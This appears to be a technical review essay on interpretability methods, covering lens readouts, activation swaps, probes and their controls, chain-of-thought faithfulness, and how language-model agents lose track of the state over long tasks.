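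When the model processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" high in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two amounts. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would have 0.5 and 3 after the edit, with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

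Across 50 two-step questions, such exchanges produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than exchanging the answers. This suggests that the edit did not simply insert the answer through a trace of "6" in the direction for "ant", since both exchanges should then have worked at the same layers.

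The arithmetic prompt is even better evidence, because the same substitute leads to different answers depending on which value it replaces. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7, while replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The direction for 63 therefore can't just be pushing the model towards one fixed output. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, so the model seems to have turned "* 2" into a single operation. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens somewhere the lens doesn't capture.

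In one experiment, the researchers built an ordinary probe direction for each unspoken middle answer, such as China, by averaging the activations over prompts that imply that answer and subtracting the average over all the middle answers. They then split this direction into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder, and used each part for exchanges on 90 two-step questions.

| Part of the probe direction exchanged | Share of the direction's variance | Answers that followed the exchange |
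|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | the rest | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens directions held at their original values | the rest | 6% |

The last row shows that even the remainder's modest effect mostly passes through the lens directions at later layers. A probe could therefore get most of its accuracy from a part of the activation with little influence of its own. Steering along such a probe could fail even though the model uses the fact.

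### The same fact in different tasks

Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" at the tokens of the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in that language, it switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

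Across eight passages, the lens showed the language about equally often in all these tasks, so a researcher with only the readout could not have told in which tasks that representation mattered. Continuing the passage requires information about its language, so the model must get that information from another representation.

In another task, the model saw text wrapped at a fixed line width and had to say how many characters a line contained. Shifting every stored count in the forties to the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. When the question asked for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S. When the model only had to continue the text, it still broke lines at about the right width, but the lens showed no numbers and the shift had no effect. So the lack of a readable count is poor evidence that the model isn't counting.

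Erasing a direction can also give different results in different tasks. Some prompts implied a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Erasing the "France" direction in the early middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the model had to name a country that the text did not describe, similar edits made it give the forbidden answer about five times as often. Running only the first task would have wrongly suggested that the model did not use those early representations.

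The researchers also erased the ten strongest lens directions at every token, excluding those for words the model was about to produce. Erasing them over the widest range of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but had essentially no effect on sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The written steps evidently replaced part of what the erased directions would have contributed.

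The biggest weakness of the lens for studying world states is that its output is an unordered list. After the box story, it might show "apple", "key" and "Box", but not which object is in which box. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can't show how a model binds concepts together. The binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt found don't correspond to words, so the lens could easily miss them. The lens also can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the lowest third of the layers, which may be due to the lens or the model.

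The swaps are unreliable for some kinds of concept. In a test with four types of question for each kind of concept, swapping one country for another worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swapping one number word for another never worked at normal strength. That is discouraging for tasks where the state is a count, although the model may represent small numbers in directions that the lens doesn't match.

### The right value behind a wrong answer

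A probe can recover the correct state on a question that the model gets wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a good example of this and a good argument against concluding that the model had the answer and failed to use it.

Six models had to track the value of a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe still recovered the correct one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the candidates would. But the probe did not outperform the model's own output scores in any of the six. These are the scores a model assigns to every possible next token, and in this test its answer was the token with the highest score. The value the probe recovered was often the one the model had ranked second.

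A small counterexample shows why the comparison with the output scores matters. Let Z be the correct answer, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let the model's final activation R be equal to Z, and let its scores for the answers 0 and 1 be

S = (0, Z − 2)

| Correct answer Z | Activation R | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

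The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on R is right on every one of those errors. The information is still present in the output scores. The second score is −1 exactly when Z is 1, so a decoder that receives only the scores also gets every case right. The model goes wrong only because it picks the answer with the higher score.

The general relationship uses conditional entropy, H, the uncertainty about Z that remains once another quantity is known:

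H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | model's answer)

In the example, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1 bit. If information were lost on the way to the scores, the first two terms would differ. Comparing a probe with the model's answer can't isolate this loss, because the comparison also includes information lost in choosing a single answer.

Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for the first gap in Pythia-1.4B with a simpler task. Each prompt listed six name-item pairs and asked for the item paired with one of the names. They trained one decoder on the final activation and another on the scores. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%, and their log losses did not differ detectably. Both decoders were weak, with only 20 training examples per class, so they could have missed a real loss of information between the activation and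 the scores.

They also tried to repair errors on this kind of task by steering. At one layer, they pushed the activation away from the model's answer and towards another one, by half the activation's length. The other answer was either the correct one, which they supplied, or the one the probe had decoded. The table gives the percentage of errors each method repaired at three points in pretraining.

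| Model | Training step | Correct answer supplied | Probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| | 8,000 | 80 | 19 | 4 |
| | 143,000 | 89 | 64 | 8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| | 8,000 | 46 | 16 | 3 |
| | 143,000 | 87 | 55 | 8 |

When the researchers supply the correct answer, the results show only that editing the activations toward it changes the output, not that the model had the answer. At step 8,000, such edits already worked on the smaller model for most errors. Edits toward the probe's answer are more informative because that answer is decoded from the activations. By the end of training, these edits repaired more than half the errors. The unedited model may still not use the direction along which the researchers edited.

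Repair rates also don't count the correct answers that steering makes wrong. Over all trials with the smaller model, steering towards the probe's answer raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training, but at step 8,000 it lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%.

The repairs in the table involve pairs that the prompt states outright. The researchers also tried steering models towards a variable's final value in real Python programs. In the model with the cleanest results, steering towards the probe's answer did better than steering towards wrong content (0.49 against 0.33). But steering towards wrong content also repaired errors in every model, so repairs on these programs are only weak evidence that the probe had found a value the model was tracking. On the boxes test, the study's probes recovered the initial contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the updated contents with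 an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that models keep no running record of the boxes, and it means there is little updated state to steer towards.

### Holding a step's state and depending on it

Once a model writes out its reasoning, a researcher can intervene on the text itself. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step, such as "15 × 2 = 32", and cut off everything after it. They then measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell:

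100 × (original margin − margin after the error) / |original margin|

The margin is the score of the correct answer minus that of the highest-scoring alternative, rescaled so that models can be compared. A result of 100 means that the preference for the correct answer disappeared, and 0 means that the error made no difference. A negative result means that the error made the model favour the correct answer more strongly.

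PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles about invented categories, provides the clearest contrast. The researchers also trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations at each step.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Puzzles solved | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.8% | 100% | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.7% | 100% | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.7% | 99% | −52.5 |

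The three models did equally well on the puzzles, and the probes did equally well on all three, but the models differed greatly in how much they depended on the written steps. Ye and colleagues believe that Gemma computes the answer before writing the steps, and that the steps are a rationalisation. The errors themselves may be part of the explanation, since the one in their printed example changes "every" to "no", which could bias a model towards answering "false".

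Ye and colleagues found an even larger gap between probe accuracy and model accuracy on a bracket-matching task, where the model reads a string of opening and closing brackets and has to give the next closing bracket. A probe on Gemma recovered the number of brackets still open with 82.0% accuracy, but Gemma solved none of the problems. They conclude that Gemma holds the correct state but fails to turn it into an answer.

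That conclusion doesn't follow. The written steps include the number of open brackets, so a probe at the end of a step only has to read a number that has just appeared in the text. That number isn't enough to solve the problem either, since the right closing bracket depends on which kind was opened last. Also, guessing among a few kinds of bracket should succeed sometimes, so a score of exactly zero suggests that something else went wrong, perhaps the format of the answers.

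The study also describes a "reasoning horizon", the step at which an error does the most damage, and places it 70 to 85% of the way through the reasoning. But by the step counts in its own table, the peak ranges from 63% of the way through to the last step. For Llama and DeepSeek on the logic puzzles, the peak is the last step, so there is no later decline to explain.

Where the effect does decline, the decline doesn't show that the model has stopped depending on what it writes. An error near the end leaves all the earlier steps intact, and these may already contain enough to answer the question. When the error is early, every later step is also lost, so the measured effect combines the damage from a wrong state and from missing text.

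## Where agents lose track of the state in long tasks

Probes and activation edits require a model's weights, which the leading companies keep private for their strongest models. Most probing studies of pretrained models also use plans of about a dozen steps or fewer. An agent, a language model that repeatedly acts in an environment and reads the results, may take hundreds of steps. Researchers can still study an agent without its weights by having it write down the current state and comparing its answer with the true state.

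This method measures the model's text, not its activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha found, using program variables, that a model can write a wrong value while a probe on its activations recovers the right one. A model can also write the correct state by copying its previous note, so a correct written record is weak evidence that the model represents the state internally.

### A record that fails before the actions do

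Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, built three simulated environments that log the exact state after every action:

- In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms, containers and slots to meet a series of subgoals.
- In GraphNav, it walks through rooms to a target, past doors that may need a key or a switch.
- In ToolDAG, it calls software tools whose inputs come from the outputs of earlier calls.

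The study varied state size and state dependency separately. State size is how much the agent has to track, which in the puzzle is the number of rooms, containers and items. State dependency is the number of conditions that tie an action or subgoal to the current state. A door that needs a key and two switches has a higher dependency than one that needs only a key, even if the building contains the same keys and switches. The main experiment used sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 and dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6, with 100 runs of up to 40 steps for each combination.

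At each step, one call to the language model reads the written state and chooses an action. A second call then reads the result and updates the written state. A third call judges whether the action was valid, but its judgment has no effect. Because the state is written down, the model doesn't have to carry it in its activations from one step to the next. An error in the record therefore means the model made a mistake in a single update to text it could read, not that it lost track of a hidden state over a long plan.

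With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent solved every puzzle of size 5 and none of size 20 or 40. At size 10, success fell as dependency rose. Dependency mattered more in the other two environments, and in ToolDAG it lowered success even at size 5.

Song and Cai then checked whether the record or the actions failed first. They counted the record as failed once its agreement with the true state, averaged over a short window of steps, dropped below one half. Across the three environments and two models, the record failed before the first invalid action in 71 to 78% of collapsed runs, by a median of two steps. Both failed at the same step in 22 to 26%, and the action failed first in at most 3%.

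These percentages include only runs in which both failures occurred. They leave out runs in which the agent took an invalid action while its record stayed mostly accurate, which would count against the claim. The agent's design also makes the record more likely to fail first, because the model chooses its actions from the record. Still, one might have expected more actions to fail first, because a single wrong fact can make an action invalid, while the record counts as failed only when about half of it is wrong.

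### A cliff or a steep slope

Song and Cai compare the loss of the state to water reaching its boiling point, though they don't claim a phase transition in the full physical sense. They argue that if errors simply accumulated, success would decline gradually as tasks got harder, whereas a limit on how much state the agent can maintain would produce a sudden drop. They count a fall of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings as a sudden drop.

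Accumulating errors can also produce a steep fall. Suppose that fatal errors, any one of which ruins a run, occur independently and average λ per run. The success rate is then e^(−λ). The table compares two ways λ could grow with size s, starting from the same value at size 5.

| Size | Same error rate per item: λ = 0.004 (s/5) | Error rate rises with size: λ = 0.004 (s/5)⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
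| 10 | 99% | 88% |
| 14 | 99% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |
| 40 | 97% | 0% |

A fixed error rate per item can't explain the puzzle results, so each item must become harder to track as others are added. But the last column comes close to the observed pattern without assuming a critical size. It reaches 50% at size 14, about where Song and Cai found Haiku's transition in a finer scan. The fifth power has no justification except that it fits, but it shows that a drop of 86 points between sizes 10 and 20 is compatible with a smooth curve, especially when each size tested is double the last.

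Song and Cai also chose the puzzle partly because it showed a steep drop. In a pilot, they looked for an environment in which both models' success fell by at least 20 points between two neighbouring dependency levels, and only StatefulPuzzle met all their criteria for the confirmatory experiments. They selected for a drop with dependency rather than size, but the selection still makes the puzzle a poor guide to how common steep drops are.

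The size at which the transition occurs also doesn't correlate very well with general ability. It was 9.8 for Llama-3 70B, 14.0 for Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o. Skill at keeping this particular kind of record may matter as much as general ability. None of the four models was close to the frontier in 2026, so we can infer little about current agents from these sizes.

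Within a single run, the loss may be more abrupt than the average suggests. The average accuracy of Haiku's record in the puzzle fell steadily, from 84% three steps before the invalid action to 68%, 51% and 39% at the action itself. But two steps before the action, about half the records had already failed, so the rest must have been roughly 86% accurate or better to bring the average to 68%, unless some failed records had recovered. The smooth average probably combines sudden losses that happened at different times.

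A few months later, Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, applied similar measurements to more tasks, this time inferring the agent's state from its logs. They concluded that the evidence does not support a "universal or sharply defined critical regime". In a simulated customer-service task, errors came in bursts. A statistical model that treated errors as independent, with the same average rate, underestimated these bursts. A model in which bad stretches tend to continue did better. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, agents abandoned wrong beliefs quickly but often abandoned correct ones too. These results support the explanation that errors make further errors more likely over the explanation that a fixed capacity suddenly runs out.

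### Starting from the middle

Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, asks whether a model does worse late in a task because it has read more steps or because the state has become more complicated. The experiments, from 2023, used the ChatGPT of that time. The task starts with ten closed boxes, each containing a key. Every step opens a box and takes a key, which permanently changes two of the 20 facts about the boxes and keys. As examples, the prompt lists all 20 facts for each of the first two or five steps. It then describes further steps without lists, and the model has to list all 20 facts at the end. In some tests, random strings replaced the terms for boxes, keys and their states so that the model couldn't copy familiar phrases.

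ChatGPT got worse as the steps went on, but the state also moved further from the simple starting point, where every box is closed. Yang therefore skipped some of the early steps and began with the state they would have produced, which kept the final state the same. For example, the model might start with five boxes open and read only the last three of eight steps.

| Example steps | Wording | Whole list right, all steps | Whole list right, early steps skipped | Single facts right, all steps | Single facts right, early steps skipped |
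|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 22% | 46% | 92% | 95% |
| 2 | random strings | 19% | 48% | 92% | 95% |
| 5 | ordinary | 36% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| 5 | random strings | 52% | 54% | 96% | 97% |

In three of the four conditions, skipping steps helped more than chance would likely explain, even with only 50 tests per condition, so the complexity of the final state can't account for the whole decline. In the fourth condition, the difference was negligible.

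Accuracy on single facts improved by only one to three points. The gains look larger because a single error makes the whole list count as wrong. If each of the 20 facts is right 92% of the time, independently, the whole list is right 0.92²⁰ ≈ 19% of the time. At 95%, that rises to 36%.

Skipping steps reduces their number, but it also shortens the text and puts a complete list of facts closer to the question, which makes copying easier. When Yang asked for the full list after every step, most of the growth in errors came from facts that the latest step hadn't affected. ChatGPT either repeated an old error or changed a correct fact for no reason. Every version of the experiment had 20 facts, so it can't show that complexity is harmless. Song and Cai's puzzles varied in size under the same 40-step limit, and the results suggest that complexity does cause harm.

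### Old mistakes and new ones

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task whose state is a single number. The prompt contains a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task requires no planning, and the current state is always in the model's last answer.

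If a model gets each turn right with constant probability p, its probability of completing t turns without error is pᵗ. This falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(p) turns, which is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy per turn can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

Models did worse than a constant error rate per turn would predict. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the number correctly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn, so errors carried forward from earlier totals don't fully explain the decline.

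To find out why accuracy falls over long tasks, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that the length of the text contributes to the decline. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, although the length and number of steps were the same. They call this effect self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they were still vulnerable to errors in it. A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

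Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that did not reason, deleting all but the most recent turns helped. This works in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs.

Newer results suggest that reasoning reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks with failed attempts in the prompt. Accuracy fell, though less for frontier models, and labelling an attempt as wrong did not prevent the bias. Models are probably more likely to reuse a failed attempt at the same problem than an old subtotal, which may explain part of the disagreement. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), performance dropped by 10 to 42% after one earlier mistake and by 24 to 62% after five.

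The difficulty of each update also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models from the same Qwen3 family keep a written counter and add one to it at each step. The models kept the counter accurate where they had failed to keep the running total, because adding one requires neither a lookup nor two-digit arithmetic.

It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning occurs in realistic tasks, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when its original cause is still present. Sinha and colleagues estimate from annotated records of failed runs that 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in an online shopping task and 20% in a test of general assistants resembled self-conditioning.

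### Files, notes and a second look

Current agents manage much longer tasks than these experiments would suggest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR that the best public models complete half of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, most of them in software. That figure is uncertain because it depends on estimates of how long people take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that if those estimates were off by as much as people differ from one another, the result would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. Even a 12-hour task is far longer than keeping a running total, which goes wrong within 15 turns in these experiments.

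Much of the difference must come from stronger models, but the tasks also require less memory. A programming agent works on files that keep their contents whether or not the model remembers them. It can retrieve the current state on demand by reopening a file, listing a folder or running the tests. If a model has a 0.99 probability of keeping its picture of the state intact at each step, the picture stays intact for 100 steps 37% of the time. If the agent checks the files every five steps, the picture only has to stay intact for five steps at a time, and the probability of that is 95%. A long time horizon is therefore poor evidence that a model's internal state lasts long.

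Agents keep notes on facts that the environment no longer displays, such as what the user asked for or which approaches have already failed. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), the model writes a summary after each stretch of reasoning and continues from the summary alone, so it always works with a short text. Writing also gets around the limit on how many updates a network can make in one pass. But a faulty update produces a faulty note, as Song and Cai's agents showed. *Beyond Memory* (2026) therefore adds repeated checks of the written state against the evidence and a procedure for recovering when the agent gets stuck in a wrong belief.

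*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes failures in which an agent acts on an outdated fact even though the current one is in the prompt. For example, an agent might ship a parcel to a customer's old address when its prompt includes a message with the new one. Better retrieval can't fix this, because the agent has already retrieved the current fact. It is less clear how common these failures are, since judges from different model families agreed only modestly on which cases qualified.

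In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and runs can exceed 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of failure and rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear connection to the context window filling up.

Mistakes can also persist in the environment. Deleting old errors from the history helped with running totals because those errors existed only in the text. But if an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing that step from its history leaves the file missing and erases the record of why. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varied the history and the environment separately and found that cleaning the history backfires in such cases. The history then looks accurate but doesn't match the files, and the agent can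 discover the mismatch only by checking them again.

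## Whether task difficulty or distribution shift explains the effect of depth

Suppose that a probe reads 90% of the facts correctly after two steps of a plan and 80% after eight. The model may be losing track of the state as the plan gets longer. But longer plans usually also involve more objects, take up more text and appear less often in the training data, and the probe may suit them less well. Any of these differences could lower the score even if the model kept an accurate record throughout.

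### Harder problems, longer texts and unfamiliar depths

In Blocksworld, plans get longer mainly because there are more blocks to move. A block can be on any other block, on the table or in the arm, so it has four possible positions with three blocks and eleven with ten. A guess is therefore right 25% of the time with three blocks and 9% with ten. If difficulty explains the fall in score, the score should depend on the number of blocks and stay level when only the plan gets longer. Researchers can test this by adding detours to a plan or by starting closer to the same final state. Yang did the latter with ChatGPT, which usually did better when it had fewer steps to read.

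Longer plans also take more text. If length is the cause, a two-step plan padded with sentences that don't change the state should score as low as an eight-step plan. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) tested length and depth separately using strings of nested brackets, where the state is the list of brackets still open. The models had trained on strings of 10 to 40 brackets with at most five open at once. One test extended the strings to 2,560 brackets but kept the limit of five, and another kept the original lengths but allowed ten open brackets. For the deeper strings, the researchers retrained the probes but not the models, so a low score could not come from a probe that had never seen the extra positions.

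Padding is impossible when the model decides how long to write. In that case researchers can try to remove the effect of length statistically. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, did this for 1,500 problems in competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to decide whether a set of logical constraints can all hold. They estimated each problem's difficulty from repeated attempts by 32 models, using the Rasch model from educational testing:

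P(model j solves problem i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ the problem's difficulty. A model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 solves the problem 73% of the time.

They then tracked the activations at one layer as a model reasoned in writing and measured the directness of their path, which is the distance between the first and last activations divided by the path's length. A straight path scores 1, but length alone can lower the score of other paths. After N equal steps in random directions, the typical distance from the start is √N steps, so directness is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400.

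For each model, Gjølbye and colleagues regressed directness on the logarithm of the number of tokens and correlated the residuals with difficulty. On the programming problems, this correction changed the median correlation for six reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems produced more direct paths for their length, although their paths were less direct before the correction. For comparable models without reasoning training, the corrected correlation was −0.04. The difference between the two groups was smaller in mathematics (+0.05 with reasoning training, −0.11 without) and almost absent in satisfiability (+0.26 and +0.24).

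A stronger internal signal of difficulty doesn't seem to explain the contrast in programming, because linear probes on the last prompt token predicted difficulty about equally well in the reasoning models and their counterparts. The pattern also held separately for correct and incorrect solutions, although more weakly for incorrect ones.

The reversal shows how badly length can distort a comparison between easy and hard problems, although directness is not a world state. Hard problems cause long reasoning, so removing everything that length predicts also removes part of the effect of difficulty. The corrected result also depends on the assumed shape of the relationship. The contrast in programming survived all four corrections tried, but its size varied. Two of the alternative corrections ranked the directness results very differently from the main one (rank correlations of −0.003 and −0.62).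 Equalising length in the experimental design avoids these problems.

A model may also fail on long plans because its training data contained few of them. *Internalized Experience* (2026) trained each model at a single depth and tested it at every depth. In one synthetic task, accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher on average when the training and test depths matched, and the advantage was greatest on shallow tests. Loss of state can't explain why a model trained on long sequences does badly on short ones.

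*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) gives an example closer to real loss. A looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, learned to follow up to 11 links in a knowledge graph. On chains of 29 links, the correct intermediate entities became harder to read the further along the chain they were. The state probably deteriorated, but the model was working far outside its training range. The study used the logit lens to read the entities, which applies the same output matrix everywhere, so a change of encoding could explain some of the decline. Researchers can test whether the training range is the cause by training one model on plans of up to 8 steps and another on plans of up to 16. If it is, the decline should begin later in the second model.

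### Changes in the probe, the labels and the sample

A probe trained only on short plans may learn a shortcut that fails on long ones. Most objects are still in their starting places after two steps, so a probe that relies on the opening description does well at two steps but badly at eight. The short-plan probe would also fail on long plans if the model encodes the state differently at different depths, which it may do, or encodes it at a higher layer as depth increases, as the pairwise method for composing permutations would predict.

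A probe trained on all depths together can distinguish these explanations. This probe should work at every depth if the original probe had only learned a shortcut, but should do worse than probes trained separately for each depth if the encoding changes. The separate probes need equal amounts of training data, because long plans are often scarcer and a probe trained on fewer examples scores lower. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a similar comparison across training time, using a freshly trained probe to test whether information has disappeared or only moved.

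Testing the probe trained at each depth on every other depth gives a grid of scores. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built such a grid for 25 reasoning tasks. They copied activations from a written chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and trained linear probes to predict which activations would make that answer correct. In both models, a probe trained on one task beat chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean AUROC was 0.71 between tasks with the same type of reasoning and 0.65 between other tasks. A grid across plan depths could likewise show whether neighbouring depths share an encoding.

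The balance of true and false labels can change too. The three-block plan from the Blocksworld section has six possible facts of the form "x is on y". One is true at the start, none after steps 1 to 3, and two at the end. F1 depends heavily on this balance. A probe that finds 90% of the true facts and wrongly marks 5% of the false ones as true has an F1 of 0.90 on a single tower of three blocks, where a third of the "on" facts are true. On a tower of ten, where a tenth are true, its F1 is 0.77, although it is no worse at telling true facts from false ones. Emami and colleagues suspected that a similar imbalance explained their low scores for "on".

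AUROC does not depend on the balance of positive and negative cases. In three of Mehrafarin and Konstas's tasks, the model has to track objects that people swap. In Llama, the share of activations that produced the right answer fell from 16% with three objects to 8% with seven, while the probe's AUROC was 0.77 with three and 0.79 with seven. Instead of using AUROC, researchers can also sample the test cases so that every depth has the same share of true facts.

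Measuring a probe only on successful plans usually hides a drop in its accuracy with depth. Suppose a probe reads 95% of the facts in successful plans and 60% in failed ones at every depth, and the success rate drops from 90% at depth 2 to 30% at depth 8. The probe's score then falls from 91.5% to 70.5% over all plans but stays at 95% over successful ones. So the validity probes' good scores on larger Blocksworld problems are weak evidence that the models kept track of the world state. Splitting the results by success shows both patterns, but it doesn't make the groups comparable, because the long plans that succeed are probably the easier ones.

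Finally, the model's record of the state may be easy to read but wrong. If the model updates each fact correctly in 98% of steps and never corrects an error, about 82% of its facts (0.98¹⁰) are right after ten steps. A probe that read this record perfectly would score 82% against the true state and 100% against the recorded state. Its score against the true state would fall with depth even though it read the record equally well at every step.

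*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes to predict the model's own answer and the correct answer at each step of written calculations. The best probes predicted the number the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy, and the correct number with 80 to 90%. Steps that the model got wrong may explain part of that gap. For a plan, researchers can obtain labels for the model's own answer by pausing a copy of the run and asking the model where each object is. The question may itself prompt the model to retrieve the answer from the text, so these labels show what the model would answer and not necessarily what it had stored.

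### What a control task rules out

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising the training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

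| Probe | Layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The larger nonlinear probe predicted random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe much more selective and barely lowered its accuracy. The last row matters most for comparisons across depth. The first layer had higher accuracy but lower selectivity than the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their tags. Scores at two plan depths could differ for the same reason, if particular objects or sentences are easier to recognise at one of them.

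In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the control task is too unlike the real one. In the real task, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how the researcher builds the control. It remains a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes.

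Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea to position in a text. Activations from early in a chain of thought produced the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Their first control gave each position a fixed random label. Their second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke the link to individual questions. In Llama, the mean AUROC was 0.84 with the real labels, 0.62 with the first control and 0.55 with the second, so position explains only a small part of the result. For world states, researchers could shuffle the labels among plans of the same depth.

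A probe can pass a control task and still use a shortcut. In the robot model π0.5, Bhardwaj and colleagues found a large gap between probes trained on task progress and probes trained on shuffled labels, even when the probes were highly flexible. Yet the output of the linear progress probe at the same layer did not depend on which object the instruction named. A probe that copies the opening description of a box story would also pass a control task, because the activations do encode that description. Ruling out such shortcuts requires a different comparison.

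### Information beyond a baseline

The simplest comparison subtracts the score of a probe trained on simple inputs, such as a story's opening description, from the score of a probe trained on activations, but this can underrate the model. Suppose half the objects in a story have moved and the activation at the last token records only the locations of those objects. The probe trained on the description gets only the unmoved objects right, and the probe trained on the activation gets only the moved ones right. The difference in scores is zero, even though the activation contains the new locations, which are missing from the description.

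Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the simple inputs to both probes. For a baseline B and an activation h, the result is

gain = score of a probe on [B, h] − score of a probe on [B, 0]

The zeros keep the inputs the same size. In the example, the first probe can combine both sources and get everything right, while the second gets half right, so the gain is 50 percentage points.

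In the language model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to decline in the higher layers when the researchers compared each layer with the initial word vectors by simple subtraction. Conditional probing showed that only information already in the word vectors declined, while what the network had added from context persisted into the deeper layers. The result was similar for ELMo. Between its two contextual layers, the simple difference fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits, while the gain measured by conditional probing fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits.

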